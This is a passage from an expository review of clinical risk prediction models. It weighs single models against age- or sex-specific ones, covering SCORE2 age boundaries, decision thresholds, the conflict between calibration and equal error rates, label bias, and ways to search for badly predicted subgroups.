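The p-values cannot support Hunter and Kelleher's conclusion that the band models were better calibrated, especially in younger people, because the tests of the two designs used very different numbers of records. The single model's p-value for the under-50s comes from one test on the whole band, about 318 records. The band model's p-value is an average over ten tests of about 32 records each, and small tests seldom detect poor calibration. With the same errors but a tenth of the records, the single model's typical p-value would have been about 0.22, almost the same as the band model's 0.23.

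The sampling also removed most of what age could contribute to the single model. For each visit followed by a stroke, the researchers chose two that were not, matched on age and cardiovascular disease, so strokes followed a third of the visits in every age band. The true shares were 0.3% under age 50 and 5.0% from age 70, so the risks predicted by the single model and the separate models don't apply to real patients without recalibration.

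The AUROCs are better evidence. In people under 50, the single model barely did better than chance, and the age-band model's advantage of 0.15 is large even though that model's average AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05. Some of the advantage may be artificial if the researchers split the data into training and test sets by visit, because the same person could then appear in both.

The coefficients suggest why one set of weights did badly. Diabetes roughly tripled the odds of stroke in people in their fifties and sixties but raised them by only about 23% from age 70 on. Judging by the published p-values, that drop is almost four standard errors, although repeated visits by the same people make it look more certain than it is. The odds ratio for atrial fibrillation rose with each successive age band, from about 3 to about 15. A single model could represent both patterns with interactions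 between age and these two predictors, but the researchers did not fit one. Their results are good evidence against giving a risk factor the same weight at 45 and 80, but much weaker evidence for using four separate models.

### Age-specific models without a fair comparator

Many papers present models for separate age bands without showing how a single model would have performed on the same patients. *Development and validation of age-specific predictive models* (2025) predicts death in the year after COVID-19 from the records of 891,246 people. Its abstract gives AUROCs of 0.79 for patients under 45, 0.83 for those aged 45 to 64 and 0.87 for those aged 65 and over, but no result for a single model, so these figures can't show whether splitting helped. The AUROC rises with age, the reverse of the Hong Kong pattern. This may partly be because the oldest band is so wide. It includes both 65-year-olds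 and 95-year-olds, so age can still help distinguish patients at higher and lower risk within it.

Molani, Hernandez and colleagues state in *Risk factors for severe COVID-19 differ by age* that their two age-band models outperformed their all-age models. They studied 6,906 adults in hospital with COVID-19 and predicted who would need a ventilator or die within a week. The AUROC was 0.80 for patients under 50 and 0.83 for older patients. The all-age AUROCs in the main text range from 0.77 to 0.80, but they are for predictions over 1, 14, 28 and 56 days, so they differ from the age-band results in both time period and patients.

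For death alone, by contrast, the AUROC was higher for all ages together (0.85) than for the younger patients (0.76) or the older ones (0.80). This difference is not evidence against splitting, because the all-age AUROC also includes comparisons between patients from different age groups. Molani and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the all-age model's AUROC within each age group.

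### What cutting age into bands costs

A model that replaces age with an age band treats everyone in the band as the same age. If ages are evenly spread and split into k equal bands, the bands keep 1 − 1/k² of the variance in age, which is 75% with two bands and 94% with four. The lost variance matters where risk rises steeply with age. In the Framingham records, 1.0% of visits by people in their fifties were followed by a stroke within five years, compared with 2.3% of visits by people in their sixties. A model that used ten-year age bands instead of exact age, once recalibrated to these rates, would more than double an average person's predicted risk on their 60th birthday and then hold it steady for ten years.

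In *Using SCORE2 with a risk chart or online calculator*, Hageman, Kaptoge and colleagues measured the effect of a similar simplification in almost a million people. SCORE2 is a European score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Doctors can enter exact values in a calculator or look up rounded ones on a printed chart. In British patients, the chart lowered the C statistic by 0.010 and raised the share eligible for treatment from 4.0% to 6.3%. The chart rounds other risk factors as well as age, so age bands alone would probably have a smaller effect.

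Separate models can avoid this loss by keeping exact age as a predictor within each band, but the boundaries are still arbitrary. One of the two COVID-19 studies split patients at age 50, and the other at 45 and 65. Cinar and Maleshkova tried several divisions and kept the one that best separated average glucose levels, but those may not be the ages at which a prediction formula should change.

Predictions can also jump at the boundary between two age bands when the true risk does not. A regression on age is least certain at the edges of its data, where the standard error is twice that in the middle if ages are evenly spread. Suppose two neighbouring bands each have 5,000 patients and a death rate of 4%, and age is the only predictor. Even if both models have the right form, the difference between their log-odds at the boundary has a standard error of about 0.20. A chance difference of that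 size would change a patient's predicted risk from 4.0% to 4.9%, or to 3.3%, on the birthday that moves them into the next band. Adding predictors usually increases the standard error.

### SCORE2, SCORE2-OP and the 70th birthday

Millions of Europeans face such a boundary at age 70, because guidelines use SCORE2 from 40 to 69 and a different equation, SCORE2-OP (for "older persons"), from 70 to 89. *Beyond SCORE2* reports that researchers derived SCORE2 from 677,684 people in 44 European cohorts and SCORE2-OP from 28,503 Norwegians aged 65 and over. A patient who turns 70 therefore gets weights estimated in a different population.

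No published study seems to have measured the change at 70 directly, but validation results allow a rough estimate. In a British cohort, Van Trier, Snaterse and colleagues (2024) found SCORE2 fairly well calibrated, but 15.3% of people aged 70 to 79 had an event within ten years, 1.6 times as many as SCORE2-OP predicted. If SCORE2 is about right at 69 and SCORE2-OP already underpredicts by that much at 70, a person's predicted risk would fall from 12% to about 7.5% on their 70th birthday. The true fall could be smaller or larger, because the ratio is an average across ages 70 to 79.

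The scores' predecessors, SCORE and SCORE OP, differed in the opposite direction. *Performance of risk prediction scores for cardiovascular mortality in older persons* applied both to the same older people in Berlin, using a predicted risk of cardiovascular death of at least 20% as one possible definition of very high risk:

| Equation | Share at very high risk |
|---|---|
| SCORE, version for high-risk countries | 45.9% |
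| SCORE OP, version for high-risk countries | 71.2% |
| SCORE, version for low-risk countries | 25.0% |
| SCORE OP, version for low-risk countries | 56.5% |
| Model fitted to the Berlin participants | 40.9% |

Changing the equation alone reclassified at least a quarter of these people. The size and direction of that shift do not apply to the current pair of equations, but the result shows that two respectable equations can give the same patient risk estimates that differ by far more than the patient's risk changes in a year.

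The treatment threshold also changes at 70, when the equation does. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* gives the European cut-offs for high risk as 7.5% for people in their forties, 10% from 50 to 69 and 15% from 70. A patient whose risk stayed at 12% would therefore no longer count as high risk at 70, even if the equation had stayed the same.

### Smooth interactions and overlapping bands

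If one dataset covers all ages, the simplest way to avoid jumps is a single model in which some coefficients change smoothly with age. QRISK3 does this within each sex's equation. In the stroke data, the coefficients for atrial fibrillation were 1.18, 1.78, 2.28 and 2.68 from the youngest band to the oldest, a rise of roughly half a unit per band, so a straight-line interaction with age would capture most of the pattern. Diabetes would need a curve, because its coefficient rises and then falls.

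This approach also uses fewer coefficients. The four stroke models each have seven predictors and an intercept, which makes 32 coefficients in total. One model with age and a straight-line interaction between age and each predictor has 16. But the team has to choose the shape of each interaction, and a curve fitted mostly to middle-aged patients can be badly wrong at age 25 or 95. Checking calibration in narrow age bands helps to detect such errors.

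Overlapping age bands suit a team that wants separate models. The team fits each model to patients in its own band and some from beyond the boundary, but uses it only within the band. With 20-year bands, including patients up to five years past the boundary cuts each model's standard error at the boundary by about a third. Sharing these patients also tends to bring the two models' predictions closer together. SCORE2-OP has a one-sided overlap because it was developed on data from people aged 65 and over but is used only from age 70. This overlap cannot remove a gap caused by developing two scores in different populations.

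To remove the jump completely, a team can blend the two predictions across a range of ages:

p = (1 − w) × p₁ + w × p₂, with w = (age − 65)/10 between 65 and 75

Here p₁ is the younger model's prediction and p₂ is the older model's. If they are 9% and 14%, the patient's predicted risk rises from 9% at age 65 to 11.5% at 70 and 14% at 75, or half a percentage point a year. Both models have to work for patients aged 65 to 75, so each must be developed on data that include patients across that range. Blending also hides disagreement between the models without showing which is right, so the team should first check both against outcomes in this age group.

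### Children and newborns

The case for splitting by age is strongest for children. *Combining adult with pediatric patient data* (Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues, 2022) lists several kinds of adult tool that have done poorly in children, including scores for other illnesses, rules for dispatching ambulances and predictions of how long an operation will take. But those tools were developed only on adults, while the study itself tested a model developed on adults and children together.

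They used Duke's records of 42,209 planned operations, of which about 2,700 were on patients aged 18 or under. The task was to predict, before surgery, who would need intensive care or a ventilator. Children needed intensive care more often than adults (36.5% against 13.7%) and ventilators more often too (8.6% against 3.5%). The researchers fitted each kind of model to all patients and to children only, then tested every version on the same 894 children:

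| Method | Intensive care, all ages | Intensive care, children only | Ventilator, all ages | Ventilator, children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Lasso regression | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.860 |
| Lasso with age interactions | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.860 |

Adding adults to the training data made no significant difference to the AUROC with random forests, but it significantly worsened ordinary lasso regression's predictions for children. Letting age interact with every predictor recovered part of the loss, and the remaining difference was significant only for intensive care.

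The interactions may have fallen short because of their form. If they were linear in age, each weight had to change at a constant rate from infancy to old age, whereas the main difference was probably between children and adults. Interactions with a child-or-adult indicator would have let the weights differ between those two groups. The combined models also dropped any diagnosis or drug recorded in fewer than 0.5% of patients. Because children made up under 7% of the cohort, a diagnosis found only in children could affect 7% of them and still be dropped.

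The two forests had equal AUROCs, but the child-only forest's high-risk flags were more often correct for children. Sabharwal and colleagues set a high-risk cut-off for each model, intending half the flagged patients to need a ventilator. Among the test children, 46.1% of those flagged by the child-only forest needed one, compared with 35.5% of those flagged by the combined forest. More than 90% of the combined model's training patients were adults, so its cut-off mostly reflected adults. Setting that cut-off on children's records might have fixed this without a separate model.

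Pretraining offers another way to use adult data. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested foundation models at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto where the median inpatient was seven years old. They pretrained versions on records from Stanford, from a Boston hospital whose inpatients had a median age of 56, and from SickKids itself. In every case, they fitted the final predictions to SickKids outcomes. Averaging their published AUROCs over eight tasks gives:

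| Pretraining | Mean AUROC at SickKids |
|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.851 |
| Boston, then SickKids | 0.886 |
| Stanford only | 0.880 |
| Stanford, then SickKids | 0.901 |
| SickKids only | 0.899 |

Further pretraining on children's records improved both outside models. The Stanford model then matched the one pretrained only at SickKids, and Guo and colleagues found no significant difference even when the further pretraining used just 10% of SickKids' pretraining data. A smaller children's hospital could benefit from needing less data. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of age, though, because the hospitals also differ in their patients' illnesses and in how staff record them.

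Newborns are even harder to combine with adults in one model. A resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. Converting each measurement to its distance from the normal value for the patient's age solves that part of the problem and lets one model cover a wider range of ages. The conversion doesn't help with predictors such as birth weight and weeks of gestation, which are central to a newborn's risk but missing from most adult records. It also doesn't help with outcomes that adults cannot develop, such as the complications of premature birth. Adult records contain no cases of those outcomes, so a separate newborn model for predicting them loses nothing by excluding adults.

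## Decision thresholds, and disparities that separate models reduce or hide

As the earlier example of younger and older patients showed, perfectly accurate predictions can still produce unequal error rates. The same can happen between women and men. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks, every predicted risk is exactly right, and a hospital flags everyone at 10% or above:

| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
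|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients | 900 at 2% | 700 at 4% |
| Higher-risk patients | 100 at 20% | 300 at 20% |
| Heart attacks | 38 | 88 |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 38 (53%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |
| False-positive rate | 80 of 962 (8%) | 240 of 912 (26%) |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |

A flagged woman is as likely to have a heart attack as a flagged man, but the threshold catches a smaller share of women's heart attacks and gives false alarms to far more men than women. Separate models would not change these figures, because they would predict the same risks as the single model.

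### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the conflict to an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017. If a share p of a group has the outcome, then for any classifier

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

For the women in the example this is 0.0395 × 4 × 0.526, or 8.3%. If p differs between two groups, they cannot have the same precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate unless the model raises no false alarms or detects no cases.

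A similar argument applies to the predicted risks themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. Let m₁ be the average predicted risk among patients who have the outcome and m₀ the average among those who don't. In a calibrated group the predictions average p, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to

m₀/(1 − m₁) = p/(1 − p)

Two groups with different values of p therefore cannot match on both m₁ and m₀. In the example, m₁ is 11.5% for women and 14.9% for men, and m₀ is 3.5% and 8.2%. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that calibration within groups is incompatible with equal error rates unless the outcome is equally common in each group or prediction is perfect.

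Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, extend the point to other performance measures. They consider six ways groups can differ, such as in their measurements or in how common the outcome is. The best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of the six, even if each group has its own model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives an example from intensive care records, where differences in death rates between the groups accounted for the whole gap in accuracy between Black and white patients.

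### Equal errors, or equal treatment for equal risk

Some people conclude that a hospital should equalize the most harmful errors across groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose which error to compare based on the decision the model supports. For a score that decides who gets support after leaving hospital, they would compare the share of cases the model misses in each group, because a missed patient goes home without help, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. For sepsis alerts, they would compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because too many alarms lead clinicians to ignore real ones.

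In the heart attack example, the hospital would have to flag about 295 of the 900 women whose risk is 2% to raise women's sensitivity to 68%. That would catch six more heart attacks but add about 290 false alarms, raising women's false-positive rate from 8% to 38%, well above men's. At a threshold of 10%, women's net benefit would fall from 0.011 to −0.015, so flagging no women would be better. The hospital could instead lower men's sensitivity to 53% by no longer flagging about 68 men with a 20% risk, but about 14 of them would have heart attacks.

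Others reply that patients with equal risk should get equal treatment. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that if a score is calibrated in every group, a patient's group adds no information about the outcome once the predicted risk is known. A woman and a man with the same 20% predicted risk then have the same claim to treatment, as long as it helps and harms them equally. In their 2022 paper on net benefit, Pfohl and colleagues tested training methods that push groups towards equal performance, using models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk to guide decisions about statins. These methods typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold.

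The weakness of this position is that "equal risk" depends on what the records contain. Suppose a test that the hospital never orders would show that 60 of the 900 women with a predicted risk of 2% really have a 20% risk, and the other 840 have a 0.7% risk. The original predictions are still calibrated, and the hospital still treats patients with equal predictions alike, but it overlooks 60 women who need treatment as much as the men it flags. A gap in sensitivity is therefore a reason to look for missing information, even when the threshold should stay the same.

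For most treatment decisions, the second position is the better default if the predictions are calibrated and the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in both groups. If missing a woman's heart attack does more harm than missing a man's, the hospital can account for that directly in the threshold.

### Thresholds that differ by sex or age

If unnecessary treatment does harm H and needed treatment brings benefit B, treating a patient is worthwhile when the risk exceeds

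t = H/(H + B)

With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%. If the same drug does twice as much harm in older patients, their threshold should be 2/11, or 18%. Guidelines already vary some cut-offs by group. For example, US guidelines recommend repairing aneurysms at a smaller diameter in women than in men.

A group may also need its own threshold because the score is wrong for that group. If women's true risk is 1.5 times the predicted risk, a true risk of 10% corresponds to a prediction of 6.7%. If the score is accurate for men and they are flagged at 10%, flagging women at 6.7% applies the same true-risk threshold to both. Recalibrating the score has the same effect and also gives doctors and patients a number they can take literally.

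Neither calculation is designed to produce equal error rates. Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, used sex-specific thresholds for that purpose in a study of 96 university-aged athletes with unstable ankles. The data came from physical tests and questionnaires, not health records. Over two years, 28 of 49 men and 13 of 47 women injured the ankle again. A single penalized regression with sex among its 14 predictors ranked athletes by risk about equally well within each sex, with an AUROC of 0.775 in women and 0.767 in men.

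Hwang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximized sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. With one threshold for everyone, the equalized odds gap (the larger of the sex differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate) was 0.384, with a 95% interval of 0.210 to 0.670. Separate thresholds for women and men cut it to 0.164 (0.044 to 0.431) without any retraining. The published rates are consistent with these counts:

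| Athletes flagged | One threshold | Sex-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a reinjury | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Women without | 8 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Men with a reinjury | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Men without | 13 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

By these counts, the gap narrowed mostly because fewer men were flagged. The new thresholds caught two more reinjuries in women but missed six more in men, so the total caught fell from 34 to 30 of 41. False alarms fell from 21 to 18. Whether that is an improvement depends on the treatment. For something as safe as balance training, four extra missed reinjuries probably matter more than three fewer false alarms.

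The size of the reduction is also very uncertain. With only 13 reinjuries among women, one woman's result changes the sensitivity for women by 7.7 percentage points, and the two intervals overlap widely. With two other kinds of model, the gap fell from 0.242 to 0.135 and from 0.234 to 0.203. A threshold based on harms and benefits avoids some of this uncertainty because the team doesn't have to estimate the threshold from so few reinjuries.

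### Why a threshold gap is a poor reason to split a model

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) shows how often groups differ at the threshold when a chest radiograph model ranks their patients about equally well. The study covered 117 models, one for each combination of nine ways of turning an image into numbers and 13 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Each model had one threshold for everyone, set to catch 80% of the images with the finding in the validation data.

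At each of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant race difference in AUROC. But the difference in false-positive rate was significant in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with medians of 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding.

The results for sex were similar. Four of the five datasets had no significant sex difference in AUROC. In the fifth, 8 of 54 models had a significant difference, mostly for detecting an enlarged heart. False-positive rates differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of 117 models in one dataset and 55 of 117 in another. The sex with the lower false-positive rate usually had more missed cases, as happens when one group's scores are higher overall.

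The evidence on ranking is weaker for race than for sex. At the first hospital, a race difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests. For sex differences averaged across hospitals, the figure was about 0.035. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether group-specific thresholds would remove the gaps.

Splitting a model changes the weights of its predictors, which mainly affects how it ranks patients within each group. If the model already ranks patients as accurately among women as among men, new weights may improve the ranking very little. Splitting also requires estimating every coefficient separately in each group and then choosing thresholds anyway, whereas changing the thresholds of the existing model requires only one number per group. If both new models are well calibrated, the gap can return, as in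 the heart attack example.

Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated patients. Group-specific thresholds narrowed the equalized odds gap in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the scores within each group improved calibration more, but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. Teams hope separate models will give better probabilities for each group, but better probabilities do not reliably produce equal error rates.

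A team that finds a gap between groups at the threshold should therefore check calibration by group, then ask whether the harms and benefits of treatment differ, and consider group-specific thresholds where the law allows them. A lower AUROC in one group is a better reason to examine the model itself. In the radiograph study, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. Even with such a difference, separate models may not help, as the results for older patients showed.

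### Disparities that separate models can reduce

Separate models can narrow a gap caused by using the wrong weights for one group. In the invented lactate equations, the true risk at a lactate of 4 is 7.6% for women and 5.7% for men. Suppose the hospital treats at 7.5%, and half of each sex has a lactate of 1 and half a lactate of 4. At a lactate of 4, a single model that ignores sex predicts about 6.7% for everyone. Adding a single term for sex raises the prediction for women only to about 7.1%, so women with a lactate of 4 would go untreated under either model. Separate models would flag all of them, as would a single model with an interaction between sex and lactate.

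Pfohl and colleagues (2025) report a real example, though it involves predicting income from US census data. Predictions for one small racial group, labelled "Other", were miscalibrated. Fitting separate models reduced the miscalibration, but adding race as an input to a single model did not. In the Stanford hospital records, separate models also improved calibration in two younger age bands, but they did not improve ranking in any age band.

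These are improvements in calibration, so a team can see them by comparing predicted and observed risks in the same patients. The problems below are harder to see because each stratum's model can look sound when evaluated on its own.

### Reports with no common comparison

A women's model might have an AUROC of 0.78 and a men's model an AUROC of 0.80, both with good calibration. If different teams report the two models, each can call its model a success without anyone checking whether a global model would have predicted better for women. The teams may also use different thresholds, so nobody notices that one model misses far more cases than the other.

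Global models, blind or aware, can have the same problem if the team publishes only overall results. But the problem is easier to correct, because all the predictions already come from one model and the team only has to break them down by group.

A team can avoid this by testing all the candidate models on the same held-out patients and reporting every stratum's results in one table, including error rates at the threshold the hospital will use. If the data come from several hospitals, the team should also compare groups within each hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant race differences in AUROC in 40 of 117 models when they pooled hospitals, but in none within either hospital that recorded race.

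To interpret a gap in such a table, Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting patients so that the groups have the same mix of predicted risks. In the example above, a tenth of the younger patients were at high risk and sensitivity was 53%, while half of the older patients were at high risk and sensitivity was 91%. If the team weights the older patients so that only a tenth of them count as high-risk, their sensitivity also becomes 53%, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap. If a gap remains after weighting, the same prediction implies different risks in different groups.

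Passing this check does not show that a model's predictions are useful. A model that gives everyone in a group the group's average risk is calibrated, so it can pass even though it cannot distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people within the group.

### Label bias within a stratum

Suppose a woman and a man with the same measurements both have a 9% risk of heart disease, but doctors fail to record a third of women's cases. In the records, women like her have a risk of 6%. A women's model fitted to those records will predict 6%, and it will appear well calibrated whenever it is checked against them. If the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 7%, it will treat the man but not the woman.

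Designs differ in how they handle the missing cases. With equal numbers of women and men at these measurements, the predictions are:

| Design | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 9% | 9% |
| Separate models | 6% | 9% |
| Aware global model | 6% | 9% |
| Blind model, other inputs reveal nothing about sex | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Blind model, other inputs give 90% certainty about sex | 6.3% | 8.7% |

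A global model that includes sex as a predictor has the same fault as separate models. If a third of women's cases are missing from the data, women's log-odds fall by about 0.4 when the outcome is uncommon, and a single coefficient for sex can account for nearly all of that drop.

A blind model spreads the error over both sexes without removing it. Its prediction is an average of the two sex-specific risks, weighted by how likely a patient with those inputs is to be a woman or a man. The woman's prediction is therefore closer to the truth, but the man's is now too low, and both would go untreated at a threshold of 8%. If the other inputs reveal the patient's sex, as height, haemoglobin and creatinine partly do, the error is no longer spread and falls on the woman again.

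Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this idea on medical images. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. Across 11 combinations of dataset and group, they measured how well a classifier could identify the group from the image. Where the classifier's AUROC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. As groups became easier to identify, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further. A hospital can run the same check on its records by trying to predict sex from the model's other inputs. If those inputs predict sex very well, leaving sex out of the model gives little protection against false labels.

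Leaving out sex is a poor remedy because women's lower recorded risk may be real. A recorded risk of 6% could mean that women's true risk is 6%, or that it is 9% and doctors miss a third of cases. Pfohl and colleagues note that nobody can detect this kind of error from the observed data without knowing how it arose. Equal sensitivity in men and women doesn't rule it out either, because a woman with unrecorded disease counts as a correct negative if the model classes her as low risk.

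The check therefore needs outside information. A hospital could examine a random sample of patients of each sex, whether or not their doctors suspect disease. Suppose it examines 1,000 women and finds 90 with heart disease, of whom only 60 have a recorded diagnosis. The records include about 67% of women's cases (95% interval roughly 57% to 76%). Dividing the predicted 6% by that share gives a corrected risk of 9% (about 7.9% to 10.5%). This assumes that doctors miss the same share of cases in every group of women, which the sample may be too small to confirm.

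An easier check is to repeat the comparison with an outcome that depends less on doctors' decisions, such as death. The new outcome may also be biased. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine tests, for example, so that label can be biased if they test women and men at different rates.

The best-known case of this kind concerns race. US health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for extra care, and in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it predicted costs, not illness. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so the score understated their needs. Comparing the score with costs alone would not have revealed this, because it was roughly calibrated for costs in both groups. Modenesi and colleagues re-examined the score using synthetic records released by the original researchers. After converting it into a predicted number of chronic conditions, they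 found that it underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'.

### Scores read as ranks

Some hospitals rank patients by risk score and, for example, offer a programme to the top 20%. If a hospital takes the top 20% from each of two separate models, groups with different needs get equal numbers of places. In the heart attack example, the top 200 women include the 100 women at 20% risk and another 100 at only 2%. The top 200 men are all at 20% risk, and another 100 men at that risk are not offered a place.

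With separate lists for women and men, the programme would reach 62 people who go on to have heart attacks. A single list ordered by predicted risk would give the same 400 places to the 400 patients at 20% risk and reach 80. The separate lists would still look fair in a summary, because women and men would have equal chances of a place.

The mistake comes from how the hospital uses the scores, so it also occurs with a global model, even one that leaves out sex, if the hospital ranks women and men separately. Separate models make it more likely because each model produces its own list, and a percentile from one looks the same as a percentile from the other.

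To check for this, the hospital can record the lowest predicted risk among patients in each stratum who were given a place, here 2% for women and 20% for men. It should also compare observed outcomes among patients just above each cut-off, because two separately fitted models may put risks on slightly different scales, as probably happened with Markus's dementia models.

### Smaller groups inside a stratum

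A women's model can be well calibrated for women as a whole while predicting far too few deaths among Black women and slightly too many among white women. These errors cancel out, just as opposite errors in women and men can cancel out in a global model's overall calibration.

Global models, aware or blind, can fail in the same way, but splitting by sex can make the problem worse because it also divides the smaller group. If being Black or having diabetes changes a predictor's effect in much the same way in both sexes, a global model can learn that from women and men together, while each separate model has to learn it from about half as many patients.

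Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, found a possible hidden disparity in chest radiographs. Their model detected 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women, so results reported only by sex would have looked reassuring. But when they sorted the images into 15 groups with a clustering algorithm, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, give or take 10 percentage points, in a group of mostly men with a high body mass index.

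Part of that difference comes from the clustering method, which used the model's own predictions. It could therefore gather images with low scores into one group, and such a group will have low sensitivity under a shared threshold. The group's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 overall, but the gap was not statistically significant. The finding is a good reason to examine heavier men more closely, but it doesn't establish that the model ranks risk poorly among them.

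### Searching for badly predicted subgroups

Teams can check the combinations they already suspect, such as older women with diabetes, but there are too many to check them all. Several methods published in 2026 automate the search.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, build an "unfairness tree". For each variable, such as age, they order patients by that variable and compare the running shares of observed and predicted deaths. If patients under 60 account for 20% of predicted deaths but 12% of observed deaths, the gap at age 60 is 8 percentage points. The method splits the patients on the variable with the strongest evidence of a gap, then repeats the search within each part. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no true gap, it still made a split 4.8% of the time.

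They applied it to six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using trial data on 30,510 patients. All six had similar AUROCs, about 0.78 to 0.82, and good overall calibration. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly appeared in the definitions of badly predicted subgroups. Every model already included age, which suggests that some models used the wrong shape for the relationship between age and risk of death, or left out an interaction.

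Most of the subgroups combined three or more variables. One of the most detailed models underestimated risk in a subgroup of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Splitting that model by sex would not have isolated these patients. Neher and Wolfson treat the sizes of such errors as exploratory, because the search selects the largest differences.

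Modenesi and colleagues reduce that problem by finding the groups in one set of patients and measuring the errors in another. They use a random forest to group patients who are similar in the features that predict the outcome. Within each group, they check whether the model is wrong on average, and whether it is more wrong for women than for men, or for Black than for white patients. An overall gap between women and men can arise because women are concentrated among patients for whom the model performs poorly regardless of sex, or because it performs worse for women than for otherwise similar men. The within-group checks help distinguish these causes, and a sex-specific correction makes more sense for the second.

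In an exploratory analysis, APACHE IVa, a widely used intensive care score, predicted more than twice the observed death rate in a low-risk group containing half of the audited stays. The analysis found no error in a moderate-risk group. The method can miss model errors that vary with a feature unrelated to the outcome, because a forest trained to predict the outcome largely ignores such features. It did poorly in simulations with errors of this kind.

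Two other tools look for disagreement between models. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes how to find the patients on whom two models disagree most. A team could use it to compare its separate and global models, then check which is right for those patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) takes a similar approach and found the clearest evidence of disagreement in a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses. Results for smaller subgroups within that group were less certain.

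Small numbers limit all of these searches. Modenesi and colleagues test a group only if it has at least 100 patients and ten expected events in each population they compare. At a risk of 1%, about 1,000 patients are needed to expect ten events. They list groups that are too small as untested instead of merging them or calling them sound.

In simulations by Roy and colleagues, a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and nothing in its output revealed the failure. A search may find nothing because no disparity exists, because the team examined the wrong variables, or because the group had too few events. Reporting the smallest gap the search could have detected in each group at least shows readers when there were too few events.

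## Running separate models: assigning patients, upkeep and the law

A hospital with separate models has to choose a formula for each patient before calculating risk. If the models are split by sex, the choice depends on a field that someone filled in at registration, probably without a prediction model in mind. A record may hold more than one such field, including sex assigned at birth, sex on legal or insurance documents, and gender identity. The safest one to use is the field the team used to split patients when developing the models, because each formula's weights were fitted to the patients recorded as women or men in that field.

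A US federal rule known as HTI-1 gave developers of certified health record software until the end of 2025 to update their codes for sex and add a field called Sex Parameter for Clinical Use (*Criteria Updates Quick Reference*, 2024). The field shows whether male or female settings and reference ranges suit a patient for a particular clinical purpose. A later federal proposal would remove demographic fields that HTI-1 had added, according to a summary on Mondaq, so a hospital should check which fields its software still offers.

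### Patients without a usable value

A patient may arrive unconscious and without documents, or their sex may be recorded as "unknown" or "X". The team then can't tell which sex-specific model to use. Software that defaults to one sex will still produce a prediction, with no sign that it may come from the wrong model. The team therefore needs a fallback, such as a global model that uses exact age but not sex. The team can test the fallback on all the held-out patients by hiding their sex, which provides plenty of outcomes. It should also check the fallback on patients whose sex really was missing, since they may be more seriously ill than the rest.

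Another option is to run both formulas. In the invented lactate example, a patient with a lactate of 4 has a risk of 7.6% under the women's formula and 5.7% under the men's. At a threshold of 5%, both formulas flag the patient, so the missing field makes no difference. At 7%, only the women's formula flags the patient, so the doctor should see both figures.

If a clerk corrects the sex field in a patient's record, or the patient changes it, the patient moves to the other formula. The predicted risk can then jump even though the patient's health is the same, as can also happen when a patient crosses an age boundary. Storing the field value and model version with every prediction lets a doctor tell such a jump from a real deterioration.

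### Transgender and intersex patients

The published validations of QRISK3 and PREVENT described earlier report results only for women and men, so they give no direct evidence of how well either score works for transgender patients. In QRISK3's data, men aged 40 to 44 developed cardiovascular disease at about twice the rate of women the same age, so changing the sex entered for a middle-aged patient could roughly double or halve their predicted risk.

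Primary care guidelines from the University of California, San Francisco (2016) let doctors use the calculator for the patient's birth sex, the one for their affirmed gender, or an average of the two, depending on when the patient started hormones and how long they have taken them. This is a sensible way to use the available calculators, but averaging assumes that the true risk lies between the two predictions.

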